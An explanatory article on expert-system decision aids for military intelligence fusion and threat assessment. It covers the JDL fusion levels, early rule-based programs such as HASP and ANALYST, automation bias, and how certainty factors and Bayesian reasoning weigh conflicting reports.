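# Expert-system decision aids for military intelligence fusion and threat assessment, and the risks of relying on them

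## What intelligence fusion and threat assessment are, and what a decision aid adds

Intelligence fusion means combining reports from several sources into one account of who is where and doing what. Armed forces use that account for situation assessment and threat assessment. Situation assessment infers which units are present, how they relate to one another and what they are engaged in. Threat assessment judges what an adversary can do to one's own side, what it intends to do and what it could do next. Staff officers long did this work with maps, card files and memory. Since the 1970s armed forces have also built software for it, beginning with expert systems, which apply encoded expert knowledge, usually if-then rules, to facts and can show which rules they used.

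Such software is a decision aid, also called a decision support system. It informs or recommends, while a person formally decides. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes decision support in this sense from physical control, such as guiding a missile in its last seconds or steering a swarm of drones. The person's decision can be only a formality, if they sign off on a judgement that the software has in effect already made. How much users trust a system is therefore a separate question from how much trust the evidence justifies.

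### One report, from collection to decision

An invented case illustrates collection. A drone photographs soldiers with two bulldozers and a gravel truck mending a road nine kilometres inside a neighbouring country, and its crew send the picture to a brigade headquarters with a time and a position.

An analyst at the headquarters already has two other reports. The day before, a listening post detected a type of radio that the neighbour's army issues to its engineers, somewhere within a few kilometres of the road. Three days ago, a shopkeeper told a patrol that soldiers had taken rooms in a nearby village. Fusion means deciding whether all these reports concern one group of soldiers, two or three, and combining them accordingly. If the analyst decides they concern one group, she will conclude that an engineer company arrived three days ago and has now started work.

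To interpret the company's presence, she has to relate it to other facts. The road runs from a railway yard to a ford on the border river. A tank division has its depot two hours from the yard. Floods washed out part of the road last month, and villagers use it to get to market. In situation assessment, she judges whether the work is preparation for tanks or flood repair. In threat assessment, she then works out what it means for her own side. With the road mended, tanks could reach the ford in a night, and only a platoon guards it. Her commander can do nothing, send another drone to look at the railway yard, or move troops to the ford. If he moves troops, the neighbour may see them and draw its own conclusions.

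Laskey and Mahoney (1997), in *Network Fragments*, give a more technical example of the same pattern. Their analyst receives a report of a radar emission typical of the Straight Flush, the radar of an SA-6 anti-aircraft missile battery, with an ellipse marking where the radar may be. She already has a photograph of an unidentified unit inside that ellipse, and a Straight Flush report from several hours ago whose ellipse hardly overlaps the new one. The new emission may come from the photographed unit. The battery in the earlier report may have moved, or a battery that nobody had yet observed may have arrived. Each possibility changes how the batteries group into regiments, and so what the regiment is probably defending. To choose among them, she uses knowledge that none of the reports contains, for instance that batteries in a regiment stand far enough apart to cover a wide area but close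 enough for their coverage to overlap.

This makes the work awkward to automate. A program for medical diagnosis can use the same list of variables for every patient. Here, as Laskey and Mahoney point out, the number of units and the relevant questions change from one situation to the next. For example, a radar's emission mode is a good clue to what a missile battery is doing, but it doesn't apply to a unit without radar.

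### The levels of data fusion

Most of the field's vocabulary for these steps comes from the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US defence research body whose data fusion subgroup drew up a model in the late 1980s. *Evolution of the JDL Model* (Steinberg, Bowman, White and colleagues, 2023), written in part by people who developed the model and its revisions, now defines data fusion as combining data to estimate the states of entities, which can be anything from a signal to a campaign. That is wider than intelligence fusion, which corresponds roughly to Levels 0 and 1 below. The examples and the last column apply the levels to the road.

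| Level | What it estimates | In the road case | Expert knowledge it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: signals and features | Patterns in raw sensor data | Shapes that match a bulldozer; the radio's frequency | What each type of equipment looks and sounds like |
| 1: individual entities | Identity, position and activity of one thing | An engineer company at work on the road | Which units own such machines and radios |
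| 2: situations | Relations among things | The company may be working for the tank division | How the army groups and commands its forces |
| 3: impact | Courses of action and their cost to one's own side | Tanks at the ford within a night | The adversary's doctrine, habits and aims; one's own weak points |
| 4: the system itself | How well the fusion process is performing | Whether the drone's position error could explain a mismatch | How sensors and sources go wrong |

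Level 3 was originally called "threat assessment". Roux and van Vuuren (2007), in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, a review of aids for air defence, explain that revisers chose "impact" to widen the model beyond military use. Park and Laskey (2018), in *Reference Model of Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks for Predictive Situation Awareness*, report that Levels 1 to 3 resemble the three mental stages in human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's well-known account of situation awareness: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning and projecting their future. The likeness is limited, because a system can display a complete Level 2 product while the officer viewing it understands very little of the situation.

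Although the levels are numbered, Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues stress that data may pass between any of them in any order. "We made it up," they write of the scheme. For example, if the analyst learns that the tank division has moved to the railway yard, she has more reason to identify the men with bulldozers as its engineers. This reasoning is legitimate but risky, because she may then count that identification as fresh evidence that the division is preparing to attack, when it rests on the division's move.

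The higher levels are harder because their models are weaker, and more computing power doesn't fix that. Steinberg (2006), in *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*, contrasts the strong physical models behind target tracking with the weak models of human and group behaviour behind Levels 2 and 3. An aircraft can travel only so far in a second, so a tracking program can discard most data as irrelevant. Evidence about a planned attack may turn up anywhere, including in a railway timetable or a politician's speech. Relations also can't be inferred from facts about individuals. Steinberg's example is that you can't infer whom a man is married to from the fact that he is healthy, wealthy and wise.

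### What makes something a threat

Steinberg adopts a definition from Eric Little and Galina Rogova, who treat a threat as the product of capability, opportunity and intent. Read as arithmetic, the definition implies that there is no threat if any one factor is zero. Capability covers the technology, materials, skills and means of delivery that an attack requires. Opportunity covers access to a target and the target's weaknesses. Intent covers an adversary's aims, such as security, prestige or revenge, as well as the means it would choose and the effects it wants.

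Opportunity includes the adversary's own assessment of the target and of what would follow an attack, including retaliation. The neighbour might believe the ford is poorly defended when it is well defended, so the analyst has to estimate the neighbour's estimate. Steinberg's scheme allows for further layers, up to one side's view of the other side's view of itself.

Intent is the hardest part of a threat to assess. Roux and van Vuuren say that capability is fairly straightforward to assess, while intent is often very subjective. For an aircraft, the cues they list include speed, heading, altitude, emissions from a fire-control radar and attempts to avoid detection. These are all behaviour, and an operator or a program has to infer intent from them because nobody can observe it. Bulldozers on a road present the same problem over a longer period.

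To make the inference, analysts interpret incoming reports using a threat actor model, which is stored knowledge of an adversary's forces, doctrine, habits and aims. Under the US Army manual *ATP 2-01.3* (2019), staff gather data on the organisation, location, strength, readiness and supply of enemy units, the signals their equipment emits and the character of their leaders. They use this data to build what the manual calls a threat model, which has three parts. The first is a template, a drawing of how the force would arrange itself for, say, an attack if terrain imposed no limits. The second describes the enemy's preferred tactics, its options if an operation succeeds or fails, and peculiarities such as a shortage of fuel. The third identifies high-value targets, the assets on which the enemy's operation depends.

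According to the manual, threat models portray how a force normally operates and how it has reacted to similar situations before. Because they describe past behavior, they will fit poorly when an adversary does something new. They will also fit a new adversary poorly, and the manual expects analysts to build a model of that adversary themselves. It also warns that political leaders may accept risks that look unwise given the state of their supply system, so an unrepaired road would not have ruled out an attack.

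Indications and warning is the intelligence task of watching indicators to predict an attack. An indicator is a type of activity that analysts treat as a sign of a change in threat. Artillery massed forward is a familiar example, and road repair near a border may be a less familiar one.

### Rules, trained models and language models

The analyst could handle the road by hand, but she could not do the same for every road, radio and rumour along a whole border, at all hours. A decision aid helps by comparing every report in the same way with everything already stored. It doesn't add evidence, and Roux and van Vuuren note that good algorithms cannot make up for missing or poor data. They also repeat a warning that an inappropriate fusion method can perform worse than the worst single sensor. Every designer, they write, must choose between pushing information to users, which may overwhelm them,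 and waiting for users to ask, which may leave the photograph of the bulldozers unseen until somebody thinks to ask about roads.

In an expert system, the form that the first prototypes took, the knowledge base holds the rules and the facts. A rule for the road might run:

> IF engineers are repairing a road, AND the road leads to the border, AND armour has gathered within 50 km of it, THEN raise the indicator "preparation for attack".

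A separate program, the inference engine, compares the conditions of each rule with the facts. When a rule's conditions hold, the engine adds the rule's conclusion to the facts, and it repeats this until no rule yields anything new. An engine can also work backwards, from a question such as "is an attack in preparation?" to the facts that would settle it. The explanation facility displays the chain of rules and facts behind a conclusion. An officer reading that chain may notice that "armour has gathered" comes from a report three weeks old. An expert may notice that the rules don't account for floods, and can add a condition without changing the engine. The chain only shows how the program reached its conclusion, and the rules may still be false.

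To build a system trained on data, developers instead supply many examples, such as aerial photographs in which people have marked the bulldozers, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the outputs agree with the marks. This suits Level 0 and much of Level 1, where an expert can recognise a bulldozer at once but would struggle to write down a rule for doing so. Such a system may do poorly in a new setting. Probasco and colleagues describe a model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston but would not necessarily do well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Examples are also scarce for threat assessment, because there have been few invasions.

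A large language model is also a trained model, and its training on a vast body of text enables it to continue a text plausibly. It can summarise the shopkeeper's statement, translate an intercepted message or list things the neighbour might do next. When asked for its reasons, it produces more text, which may not match how it reached the answer. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns in a summary of its work on military decision aids that language models can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications. A fabricated justification can look much like the output of an explanation facility, and an officer in a hurry may treat it the same way.

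Current platforms combine these techniques with large databases, and the best known is the US military's Maven. Probasco and colleagues found Palantir, Anduril, Scale AI and Rebellion Defense all promoting tools that use data fusion, computer vision, machine learning and, most recently, language models. The researchers relied largely on what vendors and officials had made public, and they say they lacked exact information about how the systems work internally.

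These platforms belong to the same subject as the old rule-based programs because they also combine reports, compare them with stored knowledge of an adversary and present a result to a person who decides. They still rely on expert knowledge, though it is harder to find. Somebody chose the categories, labelled the training images, set the score at which a detection appears on the map and filled in the table that assigns companies to divisions. Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues observe that machine learning may infer a situation directly from measurements, skipping the levels between, in which case there may be no intermediate finding ("this is an engineer company") for an analyst to dispute.

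### Validation and reliance

Verification, which is easily confused with validation, checks that a system does what its specification requires, for example that the indicator goes up when the inputs include engineers, a border road and armour. Validation checks that the outputs are right about the world, so that an attack is in preparation when the indicator goes up and none is when it stays down. A program can pass every verification test and still be useless. Validation is difficult here because attacks are rare and adversaries conceal their plans. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, apart from those built on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

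The remaining terms concern the user. Automation bias means accepting what a machine reports, or fails to report, without the checking that the evidence calls for. An officer makes this mistake by concluding that nothing is near the village because the screen shows nothing there, when a clerk never entered the shopkeeper's statement. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's advice more often than its accuracy warrants. Calibrated reliance means following advice as far as its accuracy in the case at hand justifies.

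Suppose that the aid has raised "preparation for attack" forty times in realistic trials and was right ten times. A commander who moves troops at every alarm relies on it too much, while one who has switched it off will miss the correct warnings. A commander who treats the alarm as having roughly a one-in-four chance of being right would send the second drone to the railway yard, which takes little effort and could resolve much of the uncertainty. "The case at hand" matters as well, since the same aid may be excellent at recognising bulldozers and poor at inferring what they are for, and a single accuracy figure would hide the difference. The outcome does not show whether a commander relied on the aid well, because one who ignores the alarm and sees no attack may have been lucky.

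Without a figure like ten in forty, nobody can say what calibrated reliance would be, and no such figure is public for most fielded systems. The available evidence is of several kinds. Design documents and theory show how a system ought to reason. Tests measure its accuracy under test conditions, which may be very different from those of war. Experiments on users can separate the effects of good and bad advice, but participants usually have little at stake. Inquiries after failures reconstruct a single case in great detail, but are not held for systems that worked. Observation of deployed systems shows what people do with them under real pressure, though secrecy and witnesses' own interests limit what can be learned. Law and policy establish who is supposed to check a machine's assessment and who is accountable for it.

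## How rule-based systems turned reports into warnings

HASP, an early program of this kind, analyzed underwater sound to detect ships. In 1972, researchers at Stanford University and the company Systems Control Technology began studying whether artificial intelligence could interpret signals from underwater microphones across a region of ocean. They did the work for ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Conventional statistical processing looked too expensive. HASP ended in 1975, and its successor, SIAP, ran from 1976 to 1980. *Signal-to-Symbol Transformation* (Nii, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1982) describes how both worked.

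### Ships from sound

A ship's engines, shafts and propellers give off sound at steady frequencies. These show up as vertical lines on a sonogram, a chart of sound by frequency and time, and a trained analyst can tell one class of ship from another by the pattern. The job gets hard because the lines of ships in the same direction mingle, and because the submarines that matter most are quiet. Skilled analysts use a guess about the ship to decide which lines belong together, rather than separating the lines before identifying the ships, and HASP imitated this.

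The program worked through levels. At the bottom were line segments, each summarising five minutes of sound. Rules joined segments into lines, grouped lines into harmonic sets (frequencies that are multiples of one fundamental), attributed each set to a source such as a propeller, and attributed sources to a vessel with a class, position, course and speed. A package of rules linking one level to another was a "knowledge source". One rule near the bottom runs, in paraphrase:

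> IF a new segment resembles an earlier line, AND the program no longer detects the source of that line, AND the source disappeared less than 30 minutes ago, THEN treat the segment as a continuation of the earlier line, with confidence 0.5.

Each knowledge source wrote its conclusions to a shared data structure called a blackboard, and a change there could trigger any knowledge source able to use it, so the sources ran in no fixed order. The design came from Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program at Carnegie Mellon University. The team adopted it after spending much of the first year finding that a method from chemistry software, which systematically generated possible interpretations and discarded the bad ones, would not suit ocean data.

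The blackboard holds the program's current best hypothesis, a network that links each vessel to the sources, lines and segments behind it. In one sample output, which uses flower names for ship classes, Vessel-1 scores 8.4 as a Cherry, 6.9 as an Iris, 6.2 as a Tulip and 4.8 as a Poppy. The program has assigned two sound sources to this ship because a known shaft and propeller could produce the ratio between their frequencies. If the ship is a Cherry, its propeller should also show another pattern, which the program has not yet found, so it adds that pattern to a list of things to watch for.

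The same list includes a report that a Rose-class ship is due in the area. Such a report enters near the top of the hierarchy, and the program then searches the sound data at lower levels for parts of a Rose. This saves a great deal of computing, but Nii and colleagues warn that programs driven by expectation are prone to "finding what is being looked for". A faint line that would otherwise be dismissed as noise can be classified as a Rose's propeller because somebody expected a Rose. In HASP and SIAP, the data drove most inferences, and the designers advise strong rules for checking those driven by expectation.

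The scores are less exact than they look. Experts estimated how much each rule should count. For example, one rule adds 0.3 to the scores for both Cherry and Iris if the harmonics have been stable for a while. The designers call the resulting weights "an informal measure of confidence", and a score of 8.4 doesn't mean that 84% of such ships are Cherries. The program also had no formal way to measure how far its hypothesis was from the truth. It relied on signs of error, such as expected evidence that repeatedly failed to appear or a run of guesses with low weights.

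In HASP, people picked the line segments out of the sonograms and described them, and the program worked from their descriptions. A good result from HASP was therefore weak evidence that a machine could process the sound itself. SIAP automated the extraction of lines, but its sponsor insisted on an existing signal-processing program that smoothed away clues HASP had used and split some broad lines into several narrow ones. The team had to add rules that regrouped the fragments using the program's current hypotheses about the ships. A mistaken hypothesis about a ship could then affect how the program regrouped the lines that were supposed to support it.

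### A blackboard for warning of attack

HASP's final product was a list of ships. To warn of an attack, a program also needs rules about how armies prepare for one. *An Expert System for Indications & Warning Analysis* (Lenat, Clarkson and Kiremidjian, 1983) describes an attempt to build such a program, paid for by ESL, the Californian company where Clarkson and Kiremidjian worked. The program's user is an analyst who watches the fictitious country of Upper X for signs that it will attack Lower X. She reads hundreds of reports a day, from newspaper articles to reconnaissance, and must say where and when an attack will start and cite her evidence.

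The designers chose an expert system for several reasons. Analysts already described their reasoning as rules of thumb, and they had to justify their predictions, which a chain of rules makes easier. Analysts also changed jobs often, and there were fewer of them than trouble spots.

The system held 60 rules and 170 other frames. A frame is a record with named slots, like a form. Each type of report, each indicator and each kind of object had a frame. The object frames formed a hierarchy, so a rule about tracked vehicles would respond to a report of tanks. Each rule also had its own frame, with slots for its author, date and worth, which made it easier to find the rule at fault after a bad prediction.

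The program's blackboard had two dimensions, time (in days) and level of abstraction. The three levels were specific reports (200 troops assembling at a numbered area), indicators (ground forces massing at embarkation points) and general states (Upper X's forces at full readiness). The program posted each report as it came in, ran the rules until no more fired, and then read the next report.

The frame for each activity recorded how long the activity takes, which smaller activities make it up, and which of those can run in parallel. For example, emptying a barracks is part of moving troops, which is part of getting ground forces ready. The program used these records to calculate the shortest time in which Upper X could reach full readiness, and this supplied the "when" of a warning.

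### When a prediction counts as evidence

Lenat and colleagues print two of their rules. The first, R1, amounts to this:

> IF a report says a barracks has suddenly emptied, THEN predict that within a day another report will show its troops travelling by road or rail to a nearby staging area.

The program posts the predicted report one day further along the blackboard and tags it as a prediction. Because intelligence gathering misses a great deal, a companion rule infers earlier events from later ones. If troops are on a train, for example, some barracks probably emptied a few days ago. The program records that inferred event too, because it can trigger other rules that predict events beyond today.

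The second rule, R2, moves up a level, from reports to an indicator:

> IF a four-day period contains six or more reports of troops preparing to leave their base, AND at least five of these are real reports, not predictions, AND at least four describe more than 500 troops with an air defence system, AND the indicator for civilian support and preparedness is on, THEN switch on "ground forces assembling" for at least six days, and predict reports of troops moving in those areas on each of the next four days.

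R2 thus allows the program to include its own predictions in the count. An invented run shows how much this matters. The designers don't list which types of report qualify, so suppose that an emptied barracks and a troop movement both do, and that R2's other conditions hold.

| Day | Reports from outside | Predictions from R1 falling due | Real reports so far | All reports so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
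| 1 | Barracks A, B and C are empty | None | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | None | Troops from A, B and C on the move | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | Barracks D and E are empty | None | 5 | 8 |

No reports arrive on day 2, but the total reaches six because R1 adds a prediction for each of the three observations. R2 would fire that day if it required only six reports. It also requires that five of them be real, so at most one can be a prediction, and R2 does not fire until day 3.

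The safeguard is good but narrow. Real reports come from outside the system, but they aren't necessarily independent of one another. If a patrol had seen the troops from A, B and C boarding trains on day 2, the count of real reports would also have reached six, even though they all concerned the same three barracks. The safeguard also applies only to the reports that R2 counts directly. The civilian-preparedness indicator is a conclusion from other rules, and predictions may have helped trigger it.

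### Two versions of every rule

The figures of six reports and 500 troops came from working with current and former analysts, and Lenat and colleagues cite no record of past crises that would show six to be better than five or eight. To handle this uncertainty, they gave each rule a strong and a weak set of conditions and in effect ran the whole program twice, with a separate blackboard for each set.

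The strong version of one rule requires six reports in six days, and the weak version requires two in one day. If two reports arrive on one day after a quiet week, the rule fires only on the weak blackboard. Most such differences don't matter. In a typical run, the indicators for unusual activity at naval bases and airfields came on at different times and in different orders on the two blackboards, but both reached the same general state of air and naval readiness.

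When the high-level conclusions differ, the program traces the difference to the rules responsible and lists the conditions on which the two versions disagreed. This list of "information gaps" goes to the people who direct sensors and agents. If the weak blackboard shows Upper X at full readiness and the strong one doesn't, and the cause is a shortage of reports from two garrisons, they can direct collection there. This is probably the most useful idea in the design, because an analyst with hundreds of reports can't recheck them all.

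The designers also argue that if the right conditions lie between strong and weak, the right predictions should include everything on the strong blackboard and nothing that is absent from the weak one. This holds only roughly. As they note, two reports in one day and six in six days are different tests, and neither implies the other. The system also had rules that switch indicators off. Weak conditions make those rules fire more easily too, so the weak blackboard could lack an indicator that the strong one still showed. When the blackboards agree, the conclusion doesn't depend on exactly where the thresholds lie. But both are produced from the same reports by the same sixty rules, so a false report or a false rule would distort both.

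### Tracing a conclusion back

The analyst could ask for an explanation of any entry on the blackboard by pointing at it with a mouse. The program then listed the rules behind the entry in stylised English. If she pointed at one clause of a rule, the program highlighted the reports, predictions or indicators that had satisfied it. In the invented run above, this would show her that three of the eight reports were R1's predictions.

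HASP's designers had found that users did not want the full chain of reasoning. The program dealt with all the ships at once, so a record of its steps jumped from vessel to vessel. The analysts wanted the case for one vessel at a time, with only the steps that mattered. The team wrote another set of rules to pick out the important events and put them in an acceptable order. This made the explanations readable, but it added a new judgement about what counts as important. If those rules leave out a weak step, the analyst probably won't check it.

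### From countries to the battlefield

*Expert System for Tactical Indications and Warning (I&W) Analysis*, by Kiremidjian, Clarkson and Lenat, proposed a system for army intelligence staff, who need to know whether the enemy in front of them will attack, defend, reinforce or withdraw. The paper compares the analyst to a physician who summarizes three days of temperature readings as "fever slowly increasing" before attempting a diagnosis. An indicator likewise condenses many reports into one statement. Experts would arrange indicators into a "threat scenario", a timeline of the hours before an attack.

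The sample report describes soldiers with engineer insignia repairing roads and bridges in a forest that has only trails, using more heavy machinery than the division owns. The frame scores the certainty of sources from 0 to 100, giving 80 to imagery, 50 to prisoners of war and 30 to refugees, and links the report to the indicator "increased engineering operations". Including the machinery count is sensible because borrowed equipment suggests that a higher command wants the road. The frame has no slot for a recent flood, which could also explain the repairs.

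Another rule switches on the indicator "artillery well forward and massed". Within two hours, all the division's own batteries must be in place alongside batteries from elsewhere, no further behind the front line than a third of their maximum range. The imagery must be reliable and less than half an hour old, radio traffic connected with artillery must have increased, and supplies must be building up. Once the indicator is on, a further rule predicts more communications and engineering work within two hours, which the road-repair report would fit.

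An increase in artillery communications helps to switch on the indicator, which then leads the program to predict an increase in communications. Unless the rules distinguish old traffic from new, the program could count a single burst of radio messages first as evidence for the indicator and then as confirmation of it.

### ANALYST and the knowledge bottleneck

Sixty rules were enough for a demonstration. The Intelligence Research & Development Council's *Artificial Intelligence Steering Group Trip Report* (1984) shows the drawbacks of using more. It describes a visit to MITRE, a nonprofit that does engineering research for the US government. The visitors, from a group under the Director of Central Intelligence, saw ANALYST, a prototype that combined intercepted communications, radar and other electronic emissions, and imagery for the staff of an army corps.

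ANALYST reasoned on three levels. It gathered sensor reports into groups of activity, inferred from these groups which enemy units were present and how they fitted into a hierarchy, and examined critical indicators. Some rules matched activity patterns against unit templates, while others merged, refined or purged earlier findings. The slides show a further level, analysis of enemy intentions, with a question mark in place of the completion year given for the others.

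By then MITRE had spent ten staff-years and produced 120 rules. It estimated that an operational version would need 1,500. At twelve rules a staff-year, the remaining 1,380 would take another 115 staff-years. This projection is crude because the ten staff-years also included work on the software around the rules. Later rules might have come faster, or more slowly, since each new rule has to be compatible with all the existing ones.

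Getting rules out of experts is slow, a problem known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Kiremidjian and colleagues proposed interviewing an expert, writing a program, running it on a case, showing the expert its errors, turning the corrections into new rules, and repeating the process. This works well for recovering what the expert forgot to mention. However, because the expert both supplies the rules and judges the results, a program can pass by agreeing with the expert even if the expert is wrong about the adversary.

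At the 1984 visit, Frank Stech of MITRE argued that designers should question expert knowledge systematically before encoding it. He and a colleague were adapting experiments on chess masters, who remember a position in meaningful chunks. They showed people a battle map for two minutes and had them rebuild it from memory, to learn which features experts attend to. This method can show how an expert reads a map, but checking whether the reading is right requires knowing what the enemy did next.

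MITRE also tried to have the system help develop and maintain its own rules. Katz, in *Artificial Intelligence at MITRE* (1985), describes a three-part project that used ANALYST as its test bed. First, the system would attach proven outcomes to established rules and resist any new rule that contradicted them. Second, rules that contributed to good inferences would gain strength over time, while weak or contradictory ones would fade. Third, the system would propose new rules where it kept making errors.

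ANALYST's data came from a simulation, the Battlefield Environment Model, in which every unit followed preset doctrine on stylised terrain. A rule that assumes the enemy follows doctrine would work very well there, even if it failed against a real army. MITRE's own slides list the system's limitations as an "Idiot-Savante Nature", total dependence on its experts' rules, a single scenario, and knowledge fit for demonstrations but not yet for operations.

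### Old doctrine, new moves and deception

Even a complete set of rules goes out of date. Kiremidjian and colleagues acknowledge that new weapons, new sensors and changing political and economic conditions would force frequent revision. They reply that rules are modular, so experts can add, delete or change one at periodic reviews without touching the rest. The text of the other rules does stay the same, but their behaviour may not. R2 depends on an indicator that other rules switch on, so editing one of those changes when R2 fires. Somebody also has to notice that a rule is out of date, and there is no sign of this when the rule concerns an attack that hasn't happened.

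Novel enemy behaviour is harder to deal with. In *Cooperative Analysis Expert Situation Assessment Research*, a US Air Force paper from the late 1980s, McCown lists the enemy's operating procedures, its conduct in past conflicts and crises, and assessments of its doctrine as the sources of indicators. Rules built on these sources share the weakness of the army's threat models. If Upper X moved in units of 450 men, or left its air defences at home, R2 as printed would not fire, no matter how many barracks emptied.

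The designers knew that they sometimes had no past cases to build rules from, and their clearest example is nuclear war in Europe. Kiremidjian and colleagues proposed to rely instead on expert judgement about new weapons and hypothetical tactics. Their sample rule applies when there are signs such as dispersing units, decontamination equipment, protective clothing and favourable wind. Its conclusion is that the enemy is likely to use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons within 24 hours, with a probability of 50 per cent if it hasn't done so before and 90 per cent if it has. An expert could justify a higher probability for an enemy that has already used such weapons, but neither figure can be based on a record of similar battles. Users couldn't tell this from the screen, where the figures would look the same as ones based on such a record.

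In the 1983 paper, Lenat mentions work on a more ambitious program that would explore long chains of cause and effect ending in some particularly bad result, then suggest what information would reveal such a chain early. The program might find an attack that no analyst had thought of, but it would still draw on the same facts and rules as the warning system.

To guard against deception, Kiremidjian and colleagues would not let reports alone activate an indicator. The rule should also check whether related indicators are active and whether the overall picture fits a threat scenario. Dummy guns in a field would then achieve little without the radio traffic and supply trucks that accompany real ones. This protects against a simple decoy, but less against an enemy willing to stage a whole build-up or suppress one sign that the rules require. Unlike the weather or a disease, such an enemy can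 guess much of what is in the rules, because they describe its own procedures.

McCown suggests that a program could at least recognise input outside its scope. If a field in a message matches nothing in the knowledge base, the system can flag it for whoever maintains the rules. This check would catch an unknown type of vehicle but would miss a mobilisation presented as an exercise, because every term in the reports would already be in the knowledge base.

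Computer scientists call this failure brittleness. The program does well on cases its builders foresaw but may fail badly just beyond them. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) name brittleness and the amount of labour required as the major limits on building large software, with expert systems as their recent example. Machine learning was an attractive remedy, but in their view it had trouble scaling up without a large stock of knowledge about the real world, so Lenat set out to encode common sense. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper from that project, adds that expert systems cannot detect the limits of their own knowledge. A human analyst who reads about something outside her experience usually notices that it is strange and can ask about it.

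### After the prototypes

Lenat and colleagues called their warning system "little more than a prototype" and valued it partly because it gave analysts something concrete to criticise. Later systems were narrower. According to McCown, knowledge-based systems had done best in deep, restricted domains, and the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center had built stand-alone programs for tasks such as predicting space launches and identifying objects in orbit. He wanted to link such programs so that each could query the others, much as specialist analysts do, but cautioned that the real world is always more complex than the laboratory.

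Enthusiasm had faded by 2000. In *The next 'new frontier' of artificial intelligence*, a trade-press survey, Rhea (2000) quotes Dave McDaniel, president of a defence software firm, as saying that the field had been oversold in the 1980s, when expert systems were "all the rage". Alan Meyrowitz, who directed the US Navy's artificial intelligence centre, told Rhea that the surviving rule-based systems tended to be narrower and more detailed. Data mining, which looks for patterns in large databases, had become a field of its own. McDaniel still saw a use for expert systems in sensor fusion, where they could help operators estimate the locations and intentions of enemy forces from the ambiguous signals that aircraft, warships and satellites pick up.

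## How the systems weigh uncertain and conflicting reports

In their sample report on road repairs, Kiremidjian and colleagues rated imagery at 80 out of 100, prisoners of war at 50 and refugees at 30. If all three sources report the repairs, the program needs one figure for how firmly to believe the claim. The paper says formulas or rules of thumb can combine the ratings, but it doesn't give any.

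Most fusion systems weigh reports using certainty factors, Bayesian networks, Dempster-Shafer evidence theory or possibilistic logic. The same reports can yield near-certainty under one method and only moderate support under another, so an officer who reads "0.9" on a screen needs to know which method produced it.

### Certainty factors

A certainty factor is a number that an expert attaches to a report or a rule to express how strongly it supports a conclusion. The method became well known through MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s. If two items with factors a and b support the same conclusion, the usual formula is:

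> combined certainty = a + b − ab = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Each item of evidence removes a share of the remaining doubt. Imagery at 0.8 leaves 0.2 of doubt, the prisoners' accounts halve that, and the refugees' accounts remove three-tenths of what is left. The combined certainty is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.93.

This illustrative calculation doesn't appear in the 1983 paper. The result, 0.93, measures support for the claim that engineers are repairing roads. It is not a probability of attack, since inferring an attack from road repairs takes further rules with their own uncertainty. It also isn't really a probability of repairs, because the paper cites no record of how often such sources were right.

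The formula also assumes that the items are unrelated. Bonissone (2013), in *Using T-norm Based Uncertainty Calculi in a Naval Situation Assessment Application*, describes a General Electric system of the late 1980s that made this assumption explicit. RUM (Reasoning with Uncertainty Module) offered five formulas, and the designer chose one for each group of rules according to how the rules overlapped. Three of them, applied to the same ratings, give these results:

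| How the items are related | Formula for two items | 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 combined |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | a + b, up to a limit of 1 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated | a + b − ab | 0.93 |
| One includes the others | The larger of a and b | 0.80 |

RUM had one rule that identified submarines from a radar contact first detected within twenty miles, and another that used a quiet sonar contact at least twenty metres down. Bonissone combined the rules with the "unrelated" formula because radar and sonar are independent sources. The designer had to make this judgement, and the program did not check it.

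RUM also kept two figures for each conclusion, a lower bound from the evidence for it and an upper bound from the evidence against it. In a simulated test, a cruiser had to classify an unknown ship. The program, which had about forty rules, gave "merchant ship" a range of 0.69 to 1, "submarine" 0 to 0.2 and "fishing boat" 0 to 0.02. The ship was a merchant, travelling near a shipping lane at a merchant's usual speed, and it wasn't manoeuvring or evading the cruiser's radar. A hostile ship behaving the same way would have produced much of the same evidence. Bonissone calls the experiment complete "but certainly not a complex one".

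Certainty factors typically fail by letting many weak reports add up to high confidence. Ten refugee reports at 0.3 each combine to 0.97, well above a single image at 0.8. If all ten refugees heard the story from the same lorry driver, the combined figure should have stayed at 0.3.

### Base rates and double counting

None of these formulas takes account of how rare the event in question is. Bayes' theorem does. It starts from a prior, which is the probability before a report arrives. For a rare event, a sensible prior is the base rate, meaning how often such events occur. The theorem then compares how often a report of this kind appears when the event is real (the hit rate) with how often it appears when it isn't (the false-alarm rate):

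> probability after a report = (prior × hit rate) ÷ (prior × hit rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose an attack is in preparation on one day in 1,000, and a source has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. One report from the source raises the probability that one is in preparation from 0.1% to only 1.8%. Out of 100,000 days, 100 have an attack in preparation, and the source reports it on 90 of them. It also raises a false alarm on 4,995 of the 99,900 quiet days, so only 90 of its 5,085 reports are right.

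The source is still useful, since each report multiplies the odds of an attack by 18 (0.9 divided by 0.05). A second report from a source with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 18 again if it is independent, but should not change them if it only repeats the first.

| Reports received | Probability if the reports are independent | Probability if all repeat one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
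| 2 | 24.5% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 1.8% |

Double counting means treating evidence as new when it is already in the calculation. If a headquarters receives one refugee's story through three agencies and counts it as three independent reports, it can conclude that an attack is probable when the evidence still makes it very unlikely.

Reports can also depend on each other even when no source quotes another. Suppose the 5% of false alarms all come from days when the army is mending flood damage. A drone and a patrol might then both report engineers on the road, independently and truthfully. The second report makes it more certain that engineers are there, but it adds almost no evidence about whether they are preparing an attack, because flood repairs would also produce both reports.

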